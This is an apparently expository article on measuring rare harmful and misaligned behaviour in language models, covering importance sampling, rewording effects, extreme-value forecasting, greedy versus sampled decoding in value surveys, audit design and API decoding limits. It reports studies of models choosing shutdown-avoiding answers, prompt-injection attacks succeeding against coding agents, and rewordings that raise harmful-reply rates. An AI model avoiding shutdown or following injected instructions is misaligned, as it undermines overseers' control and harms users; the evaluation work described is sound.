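Another approach, used in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), divides a rare event into stages. If one reply in ten passes a mild threshold of severity, one in ten of those passes a stricter one, and so on for six stages, the final probability is 1 in a million. Each stage needs only enough samples to estimate a probability of 1 in 10. The method requires a score that rises gradually towards the bad outcome, but Yang, Mittal and colleagues point out that many serious failures, such as an agent deleting important data, either happen or don't.

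None of these methods is reliable enough yet to use without checking. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compares several of them on an event with a probability of about 9 in 100,000. The best settings came within 12% of that figure. A competing method's estimates were 70% too high on average, and 7.5% of its runs returned an estimate of zero. Yang, Mittal and colleagues report that, in their tests, Dorman and colleagues' method never found the event when its probability was below about 1 in 100,000. These methods can therefore return an estimate of zero for an event that is possible.

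### A small change in wording

Each rate so far is for one exact wording of a request. To see how much the wording matters, Angell and colleagues had another company's model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewrites varied the wording as one would expect different users to, and weren't jailbreaks. They often changed the estimated harm rate by several orders of magnitude.

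One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The estimated harm rates were:

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | about 1 in a million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 1 in 8 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

Llama's most harmful rewrite only replaced a few words with near-synonyms. These figures compare one wording with the worst of 25, so they exaggerate the effect of a typical rewording, just as the worst of 10,000 samples exaggerates what a typical sample does. But the large differences are real. Angell and colleagues drew 100 plain samples for each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the requests with the original wordings and 61% with the rewrites that importance sampling had picked as the worst. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%.

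This affects how an evaluator should divide a fixed number of samples among wordings. Suppose that one wording in 25 has a harm rate of 28% and the others have practically none. A hundred samples of a single safe wording would yield no harmful replies, whereas a hundred samples with a randomly chosen wording each time would yield at least one about two times out of three. A greedy test that used many wordings might still miss the harmful one, because a model that complies 28% of the time can easily have a refusal as its greedy reply.

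### Rare prompts

A system that decodes greedily can also misbehave rarely, if only a few prompts trigger the misbehaviour. Wu and Hilton studied this case in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They generated random prompts of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or fragments of code, and asked how often a small model's most probable next token would be one particular token. They chose tokens that ranked first on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion prompts, and measured the true frequencies by running about 4 billion prompts of each kind.

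Each estimation method then had only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once. Importance sampling over prompts did best. It concentrates on prompts that make the token more likely and then reweights, as the later methods do with replies. A second approach records the network's internal activity on ordinary prompts and extrapolates to the rare cases, so it never has to find a prompt that triggers the token. It was less accurate but still better than plain sampling.

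In a follow-up by Parulekar and Liu (2026), *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, importance sampling often found no triggering prompt for the rarest tokens and returned zero, while Wu and Hilton's extrapolation tended to overestimate. Overestimating may be a practical advantage for an evaluator who mainly fears missing a catastrophe, though perhaps not for one who has to investigate every alarm.

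These experiments used models with one to four layers and single-token outputs, a much simpler setup than a chatbot answering real users. They still show that sampling isn't the only source of rare failures.

### Forecasting a deployment from a small test

Before a release, a company may be able to test thousands of prompts, while its users will send billions. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict the worst of the later prompts from the earlier ones. Their method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample grow with the size of the sample:

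1. Measure the behaviour rate p for each test prompt.
2. Convert each rate to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in a large deployment.

In effect, the method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −log p for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a rate of 10^-8 and the worst of 1,000 has a rate of 10^-4, which halves the exponent. The method then forecasts 10^-2 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 10^-1 for the worst of 100,000. The company would expect one of those 100,000 prompts to work one time in ten, even though none of its 1,000 test prompts worked more than one time in 10,000.

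Jones and colleagues tested this with prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they went from 900 prompts to 90,000. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

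In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence in place of the behaviour rate, because sampling every prompt thousands of times would have taken too much compute. They acknowledge that this measure misses outputs that give the same instructions in a different word order.

They also ran a smaller test with real samples. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 10,000 prompts at least 100 times each, and a reply counted as harmful if it contained a keyword for the substance. Forecasts of the highest rate were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5, although some curves didn't follow the expected line. Angell and colleagues suggest estimating the rates by importance sampling, which would remove the need for a fixed sentence.

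Angell and colleagues made their own forecast without extrapolating. If a fraction F of the test prompts have a harm rate at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − F^n. If F is 99%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts exceeds the threshold. The forecasts matched the results well, but the test was easy because the 7,725 rewrites were split at random, so nearly every "new" prompt was a rewording of a request that the forecast had already used.

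Real users may differ from test prompts in ways that a random split can't reproduce, and attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail. Jones and colleagues didn't test either case, and their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their tests. Going from thousands of prompts to billions would mean extrapolating about a millionfold.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-choice questions in which one answer was misaligned, for instance because it avoided a shutdown, and varied the system prompt. With two choices, greedy decoding picks the misaligned answer only when its probability passes 50%, so a greedy test gives the same safe result whether that probability is 49% or one in a million. Jones and colleagues used the probabilities to forecast how often new system prompts would push the model past 50%, based on tests in which none had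 done so. The greedy answers in those tests were all safe, so they could not have supported such a forecast on their own. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11.

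## Can a model's top answer stand for its opinions and values?

Researchers often study a model's opinions and values by giving it multiple-choice questions, many of them from surveys of people. This format makes it easy to compare the top answer with the whole distribution, because there are only a few possible answers and each can be a single letter. An evaluator who can see the token probabilities can read off the probability of each letter from one run, without sampling.

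Suppose a survey has 100 political questions, each with a left-wing and a right-wing answer:

| The model's probabilities | Left-wing answers, greedy | Left-wing answers, sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 51% left on every question | 100 | about 51 |
| 49% left on every question | 0 | about 49 |
| 99% left on every question | 100 | about 99 |
| 51% left on 50 questions, 51% right on the other 50 | 50 | about 50 |

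Under greedy decoding, the 51% model looks unanimous, just like the 99% model, and opposite to the 49% model, which differs from it by only two percentage points. Under sampling, the 51% model looks evenly split, which it nearly is. The last row shows that the exaggeration depends on many small leanings in the same direction, since opposite ones cancel out.

If a model gives the same answer 99% of the time, greedy decoding overstates that answer's share by only one percentage point, so the model's top answers are a fair summary. The error in surveys that use greedy decoding therefore depends on how concentrated real models' answers are.

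### Some models nearly always choose the same option

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine early models 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer option, left out refusals, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, typically assigned more than 99% of the probability to one option.

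That model's top answers accurately summarized its own distribution but were a poor guide to whose opinions it shared. They were close to the most common views of liberals and moderates, so comparing only top answers would have made the model look highly representative of Democrats. But Democrats disagree with one another, and the model hardly ever departed from the majority view. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%.

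GPT-4o, a later model, was less extreme. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had it answer survey questions as imaginary Americans. They ran each of 100 combinations of person and question 50 times at temperature 1. In 57% of the combinations the answer never changed, and in 80% the same answer came up more than 90% of the time. A survey that recorded only the model's most probable answer would describe most of these combinations well but could badly misdescribe the remaining fifth.

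Models also differ greatly in how concentrated their answers are. *CogGym* (2026) compares how much answers vary in cognitive experiments, which raise the same issue as opinion surveys. At temperature 1, GPT-5.2's answers varied 72% as much as people's, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38%, Gemma 4's 14% and Claude Opus's 10%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a result about one model's top answers holds for another.

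### Describing a population and answering like one

A model that always gives the same answer can't reproduce the range of answers in a divided population. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) defines a population as having no clear majority if no answer gets more than 60%. That was true of 56.8% of the question-country pairs in a large collection of international surveys.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, measured how closely models match such populations. They asked models to answer as members of a group, such as Democrats, and computed the total variation distance from that group's real answers:

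distance = ½ × sum of |model's share − people's share| over all options

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If people split 60/40 and a model splits 99/1, it is 0.39. These are the averages for GPT-4 over surveys of political opinions, global attitudes and interest in books:

| Source of the distribution | Distance from people's answers |
|---|---|
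| GPT-4's option probabilities | 0.550 |
| The same probabilities after a temperature adjustment | 0.273 |
| GPT-4 writes 30 simulated answers in a row | 0.278 |
| GPT-4 states the percentages | 0.229 |
| Equal shares for every option, without any model | 0.363 |

GPT-4's option probabilities matched people's answers less closely than equal probabilities for every option did. The temperature adjustment halved GPT-4's distance from people's answers, so the original probabilities did contain information about people's views, but those probabilities were far too extreme.

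GPT-4 did best when it stated the percentages. Jang and colleagues found the same with GPT-4o, whose stated percentages had a distance of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for answers pooled from many imaginary people (lower is better). *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports this pattern for most general-purpose models, though models trained specifically on data about human behaviour tended to do better when sampled.

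In a simpler test, Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 runs, although it could state the 70/30 split correctly. Their conclusion that tuned models "do not sample from distributions" goes too far, because the decoder did sample from the model's distribution. That distribution was much more concentrated than the one in the instructions. Stated percentages are therefore good evidence of what a model has learned about people but poor evidence of how it will answer.

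Newer models still have this problem. In the 2026 study *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, GPT-6-sol played imaginary citizens answering seven survey items, and their answers differed from the real population's by an average of 31 percentage points. On housing, 98.8% of the simulated citizens put a dedicated supply of housing among their top two choices, compared with 33.7% of real people.

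Raising the temperature may not help much either. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) reports that average agreement with people's choices was 0.542 at temperature 0 and 0.540 at 0.7, and that the higher temperature didn't reproduce the variety of human views.

### The letter and the written answer can disagree

Reading a model's opinion off the probabilities of the option letters assumes that its reply would begin with one of them. Suppose its first token is "I" (the start of a refusal) with a probability of 96%, "B" with 3% and "A" with 1%. An evaluator who keeps only A and B and rescales their probabilities will report a 75% preference for B, but the model would almost always refuse to answer.

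*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared each model's most probable answer letter with the answer it wrote out in full on 414 opinion questions. The two disagreed on 66.2% of questions for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained much of the disagreement, but there were many other mismatches. The written answers came from greedy decoding, so a model could give two different "top answers" to the same question even without random sampling. *Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) also found that option probabilities match generated answers poorly.

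In Wang and colleagues' tests, written answers usually changed less when the options were shuffled. *Look at the Text* (2024) also reports that written answers are more robust. But in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025), Shen, Singh and colleagues gave models 206 questions from the World Values Survey and found that neither method was consistently more robust to changes in the prompt.

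A fixed answer format may help more than a choice between letters and free text. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) produced 32 million simulated survey answers with ten open models. They changed the order of the options and whether the options had letters, then measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For their largest models, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 when the model had to write one valid option in a fixed format. The way answers are collected can also matter more than the decoding method. In the same study, switching between greedy decoding and the default temperature had no clear effect on how well models predicted individual people's answers.

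### Order and wording can change the top answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 questions from international surveys at temperature 0. They reversed the answer scale, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher could therefore mistake a format effect for a cultural leaning. In a small model tested in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the scale moved average answers by about 0.20.

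A model's top answer is especially easy to change when the leading answers have similar probabilities. Shen and colleagues point out that probabilities of 10% and 90% give the same top answer as 40% and 60%, but a slight change in the prompt can reverse only the closer pair. Consistent with this, they found that most models trained only to continue text had smaller shifts in probability than the instruction-tuned versions but changed their top answers more often.

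However, a highly probable answer isn't necessarily a stable one. After Wang and colleagues showed the largest Llama 2 model a sample question with the answer "C", its most probable letter was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under a different instruction. An option with 99% probability is a fair summary of a model's opinion only if it remains the most probable when the evaluator reorders the options and rewords the question.

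### What does a spread of answers mean?

If a model agrees with a statement half the time, it might combine conflicting values, have no settled view, or be reacting to the format. To find out whether format is responsible, an evaluator can use several wordings and split the variance of the answers into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each wording + variance between the wordings' averages

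Suppose that agreement scores 1 and disagreement 0, and that there are two equally common wordings:

| Model and decoding | Agreement, wording 1 | Agreement, wording 2 | Variance within wordings | Variance between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided model, sampled | 55% | 45% | 0.2475 | 0.0025 |
| Format-driven model, sampled | 95% | 5% | 0.0475 | 0.2025 |
| Either model, greedy | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 |

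Each model agrees half the time overall, but sampling shows that only one of them depends heavily on the wording. Greedy decoding makes the two look identical, so the undecided model also seems completely controlled by the wording.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found this effect in real models. They gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. They used 300 combinations of language, instructions, option order and other features per condition, and computed each position from the full option probabilities. In the four largest models, the total variation stayed roughly the same at lower temperatures, but more of it came from differences between prompts. This shift was strong in the Qwen models and slight in the Gemma models, whose probabilities seem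 to have been concentrated already. A greedy survey with one prompt would miss the variation between prompts.

Debevc and colleagues also used top answers to check whether a model's position near the centre reflects moderate views. They counted how often the top answer leaned towards the libertarian left, the direction earlier studies had reported. The largest Gemma model's top answer leaned that way on about 70% of the statements. The smallest model's did so on 50%, the rate expected by chance, so its position near the centre was not evidence of moderate views. The top answer suits this check because changing the temperature doesn't affect which option ranks first.

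Another test is to let the model decline to choose. *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 study of models' values, forced models to choose between outcomes such as saving lives in one country or another. Its results suggested that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. When Khan and colleagues offered GPT-4o a neutral option, it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. Without that option, it again favoured some countries over others.

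A forced choice can turn a slight leaning into a ranking, as in the 51% example. But the neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o has no leaning, since it may have learned to answer such questions neutrally. Both results describe how the model behaves, and which one matters depends on whether a real task would let it abstain.

Conflicting values are harder to tell apart from indecision, because both can produce varied answers to the same wording. The earlier idea of a model as a mixture of characters suggests a possible test. An evaluator could ask ten related questions in each of many conversations. If every answer is a separate coin toss, at least nine of the ten will favor the same side in only about 2% of conversations. If the model mixes two coherent outlooks, this should happen much more often. The evaluator would have to phrase some questions in reverse to catch a model that just keeps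 agreeing. Even then, the answers might be consistent only because the later ones follow a random first answer.

If the spread in a model's answers comes from uncertainty about a fact, such as whether a policy reduces crime, stating the fact in the prompt should reduce the spread. Any spread that remains would be better evidence of conflicting values, provided it also persists when the format changes.

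It is less clear that survey answers predict what a model favours in practice. Shen and colleagues described everyday situations, such as a spouse who wants their elderly parents to move in, and asked models to rate possible actions. Even after averaging over prompts and option orders, the correlation between a model's survey answers and its ratings was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. GPT-4 wrote the situations, and the models rated actions but didn't take them, so the true link could be stronger or weaker. The correlations used the probabilities of the options, so looking only at top answers doesn't explain why they were weak.

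## Which decoding settings do alignment evaluations use, and when is greedy decoding justified?

Many evaluators use the default decoding settings of their benchmark or software. Two widely used collections of harmful requests specify greedy decoding. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) takes one greedy reply of up to 512 tokens per test prompt, and *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) sets the temperature to 0 and stops each reply at 150 tokens. Both benchmarks are mainly for comparing attacks and defences, and a fixed decoding rule makes those comparisons easier to repeat.

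General evaluation toolkits have different default decoding settings. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness decodes greedily unless a task is configured to sample. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's toolkit, runs each prompt once at the provider's default temperature, which usually means sampling. If two teams ran the same questions with these defaults, one team using each toolkit, one could get a greedy score and the other a sampled one.

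One sample per prompt is a better default than it sounds, at least for estimating an average. Suppose an evaluator can afford B replies and draws k of them for each prompt, so that there are B/k prompts. Then:

variance of the estimated average = (k × variance of the rates between prompts + average variance within a prompt) / B

For a fixed total number of sampled replies, an estimate of the average harmful-reply rate is most precise with one sample per prompt. Suppose a tenth of all prompts get a harmful reply half the time and the rest never do, so the average rate is 5%. The standard error is 0.7 percentage points with one sample for each of 1,000 prompts, but 1.6 points with ten samples for each of 100 prompts. Sampling one reply also takes no more compute than generating one greedily, so saving compute isn't a reason to prefer greedy decoding.

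However, one draw per prompt doesn't give the rate for any particular prompt. The evaluator in this example, seeing 5% harmful replies, couldn't tell whether every prompt carries a 5% risk or a tenth of them carry a 50% risk and the rest carry none. Ten draws per prompt would distinguish the two cases, since in the second case each dangerous prompt would typically give about five harmful replies.

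### What the rates in system cards cover

AI companies report their own tests in system cards, documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's broadest alignment test runs 2,300 sessions on each model, about two for each of roughly 1,150 handwritten scenarios, according to the summary *Automated Behavioral Audit*. An investigator model plays the user and simulates the results of tool calls, and a separate judge model scores the tested model's behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions.

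This design suits comparisons between models. Anthropic used it that way in July 2026, when it called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit. But the design gives very little information about any one scenario. After two clean sessions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of bad sessions is still about 78%.

Even two sessions per scenario can show whether misbehaviour is concentrated in a few scenarios, if the company publishes how often both sessions went wrong. Suppose 2% of sessions, or 46, contain some misbehaviour. If every scenario carries the same 2% risk, the expected number of scenarios in which both sessions go wrong is about 0.5. If the model instead always misbehaves in 23 scenarios and never in the others, the overall rate is still 2%, but both sessions go wrong in 23 scenarios.

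In an audit, the investigator writes new messages for each session, so two sessions on the same scenario contain different prompts and aren't random draws from a single one. The investigator can also write the beginning of the target's reply, and rewind or restart the conversation. If it rewinds repeatedly, the target gets several chances to misbehave in one session, so the share of bad sessions could be well above the share of bad replies.

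Tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, can involve far more attempts. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If those are rates per attempt and are the same in every scenario, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time against Fable 5 and 99% of the time against Opus 4.8. To judge how safe it is to leave the model running on untrusted code, a company needs both the success rate per attempt and the chance of at least one success over many attempts.

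### Outside evaluators are losing the choice

People outside the three largest American AI developers test the companies' models through a programming interface that once let them set the temperature. All three companies have now removed that option for many of their models.

OpenAI did so first. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, users compiled a table of supported settings for its developer forum. The table goes back to o3-mini, from January 2025, and shows that OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings. Other users reported in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* that GPT-5 mini and nano accept only a temperature of 1. For its current models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from requests unless reasoning effort is set to "none", a level that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer.

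Anthropic began restricting decoding settings with Claude Opus 4.7, launched on 16 April, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value return an error on Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. In August, Anthropic removed the three settings from the main functions of its Python library. According to the October notes, requests that use non-default values can also return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5.

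Google made this change on 21 July 2026, when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google, 2026). The change also applies to all later Gemini releases. The interface ignores custom decoding settings for these models, and Google says that future generations will return an error instead. Google had already warned that low temperatures can make Gemini 3 loop, which may be part of the reason for the change.

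| Company | Models | What happens to a custom temperature | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reasoning models, unless reasoning is off | Not supported | January 2025 or earlier |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5; possibly Haiku 5.5 | Error | April 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and later models | Ignored, later an error | July 2026 |

So nobody outside the company can run a greedy test on most of these models through the public interface. Some of OpenAI's smaller models, such as GPT-6 Luna, still allow one with reasoning off, but the result describes a mode that many users won't use. A sampled test has to use whatever settings the provider has fixed. If the provider changes them, the measured rates could change even though the weights haven't, and an outsider would have no direct way to learn why.

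A setting that the interface ignores is worse for an evaluator than one that causes an error. OpenRouter (2026), a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, ignores the sampling settings for Claude Opus 4.7. Someone who tests Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter with the temperature set to 0 will get random draws and may publish them as greedy results.

Old test scripts can go wrong in the same way. Since 8 October 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A script that ran a greedy safety test on the older model in September would probably still run in November, but it would test the newer model and use sampling. An evaluator can check for this by asking for a short story ten times at temperature 0. If the stories differ from the first sentence onwards, the temperature setting almost certainly had no effect.

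The withdrawal goes beyond temperature, and the other losses may matter more:

- **Token probabilities.** OpenAI also tells developers to remove the option that returns them, again unless reasoning is off. Without them, an evaluator can't read a survey answer's probability from a single run.
- **Starting the model's reply.** On Gemini 3.6 Flash, a request that ends with a partly written reply returns an error, and so does one on Claude Fable 5. Macar and colleagues resampled from the middle of a chain of reasoning, and an outsider can't do that directly without this feature.
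- **Several replies per request.** Google doesn't support the setting for this in Gemini 3 models, so a hundred samples take a hundred requests.

Being forced to sample helps evaluators estimate what customers will see, but it's a drawback for everything else greedy decoding is good for. Scholten and colleagues complained that developers test without random draws and deploy with them. Fixed settings remove that mismatch for anyone testing through the interface. Customers can't raise the temperature either, so an evaluator has less reason to worry about what the model would do at temperature 2.

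It's hard to recover the greedy reply from samples. The most common first token in a large batch is probably the greedy one, but to find each later token, an evaluator must keep only the samples that match the greedy reply up to that point. If the greedy token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, only 0.5% of samples match after 50 tokens, so 10,000 samples leave about 50. Hidden reasoning makes recovery even harder because the evaluator can't see the early tokens.

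### Where greedy decoding earns its place

Greedy decoding is most useful for checking whether a model's behaviour has changed. Suppose a developer updates the software that runs a model without touching the weights. If the greedy replies to 500 prompts are identical before and after, the update probably hasn't changed the model's behaviour. Sampling is poorly suited to this check because the developer would need about 8,000 samples from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 95% to 94%.

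Greedy decoding works less well as a regression test after further training, because the greedy reply can remain a refusal while the refusal rate falls a long way. Conversely, if a compliant opening went from slightly less probable than the leading refusal to slightly more probable, the result would change from a pass to a failure, although users would hardly notice the difference. A greedy test takes little compute and is fine as a nightly check, provided that someone also samples replies before a release.

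Greedy decoding is also useful for debugging. If a greedy run fails, an engineer can change one line of the system prompt, rerun it and see whether the failure is gone. With sampling, the engineer would have to compare failure rates before and after the change. But greedy decoding helps only with failures that occur under it. A failure that appeared once in 500 samples will usually not recur in a greedy rerun, so the engineer should save the full text and, where the software allows it, the random seed.

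Greedy decoding also makes sense for a judge model, because random variation in the labels adds noise without adding information about the model under test. Larsen's judge sometimes gave different labels to identical replies. Evaluators who use a recent commercial model as the judge may no longer be able to use greedy decoding.

Some products run at temperature 0. A company that extracts dates from contracts or sorts support messages into categories usually wants the most probable answer. Its customers will get greedy outputs, so evaluators should test those. Sampling at temperature 1 would measure failures that the customers never see. The remaining risk comes from unusual inputs, so evaluators who can run more tests should use them to try more prompts.

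These uses depend on the greedy output being repeatable or being what the user gets, so it doesn't have to be typical of the model.

### Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same text

However, responses at temperature 0 are only approximately repeatable. An older Google Cloud guide, *Experiment with parameter values*, describes them as "mostly deterministic", with a small amount of variation still possible. Fixing the random seed doesn't remove this variation either, according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*.

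The variation begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

1. Starting from the left, 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again.
2. Starting from the right, 4 + 4 = 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

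A language model adds up enormous numbers of products for every token. Hardware rounds these sums, so the results can differ very slightly between runs. When two tokens are almost tied, these tiny differences can decide which one comes first. After that the texts diverge, because each later token depends on the earlier ones.

The order of addition can change between two runs of the same prompt because a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the routines that run the model split up their sums. The order for one user's prompt therefore depends on how many other people are using the server. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gave this explanation and argued that a common alternative, that the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong.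 The routines usually give the same result if they get exactly the same batch of work.

Horace He and colleagues asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters for 1,000 replies about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature 0. They got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 going on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight that he was born in "New York City". When the researchers replaced the routines that carry out the model's calculations with ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, an improved version of these routines slowed generation from 26 seconds to 42.

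A near-tie is unlikely at any one token, but a longer reply has more chances to contain one. If one token in 1,000 is close enough to a tie for rounding to matter, a 100-token reply has about a 10% chance of containing such a token, and a 1,000-token reply has about a 63% chance. 10,000 tokens of reasoning will almost certainly contain one.

Different wording often doesn't matter, as with Queens and New York City, but sometimes the final answer changes too. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on each of eight common tasks, with settings that should have made them deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. They also report a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible performance, calculated by taking the best of the ten answers to every question and then the worst. Like the worst of many samples,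 that gap is far more extreme than normal runs would produce.

The variation between greedy runs can't stand in for sampling, because rounding errors only change the output when the leading tokens are nearly tied. In the borderline-request example, the two leading tokens were five percentage points apart, so rounding errors would almost never change which one was chosen. If the two had been tied, the runs might have split between them in proportions that depended on the server's traffic, not on the model's probabilities.

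### What an evaluation report should state

Evaluators could prevent most of the confusion between greedy and sampled results by publishing a few more details. They should first report the exact model version, the date, the system prompt, the reasoning effort, and the temperature, top-p and top-k. If the provider fixed the last three, they should say so, and they should also say whether the interface applied the values they requested.

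Next come the number of prompts and the number of samples for each, then the behaviour rate with an interval, and finally the worst case. An invented result shows why all of them are needed. An evaluator draws 50 replies to each of 400 harmful requests:

| Requests | Harmful replies to each | Total harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 of 50 | 200 |
| 40 | 1 of 50 | 40 |
| 352 | 0 of 50 | 0 |

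The average rate is 240 out of 20,000, or 1.2%. For a claim about harmful requests in general, the 95% interval should treat the 400 requests as independent, which gives a range of roughly 0.5% to 1.9%. Most of the harmful replies came from eight requests, and another set of 400 might easily have contained four such requests or twelve. Treating the 20,000 replies as independent would ignore this variation and give a narrower interval, from about 1.0% to 1.4%.

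The worst request got a harmful reply half the time, about 40 times the average rate. At least one harmful reply in 50 tries came back for 12% of requests, a figure that depends on the number of tries. A greedy test of the same model would most likely have found between zero and eight harmful replies, or 0% to 2%, depending on whether the rate of harmful replies to each of the eight dangerous requests was above or below half.
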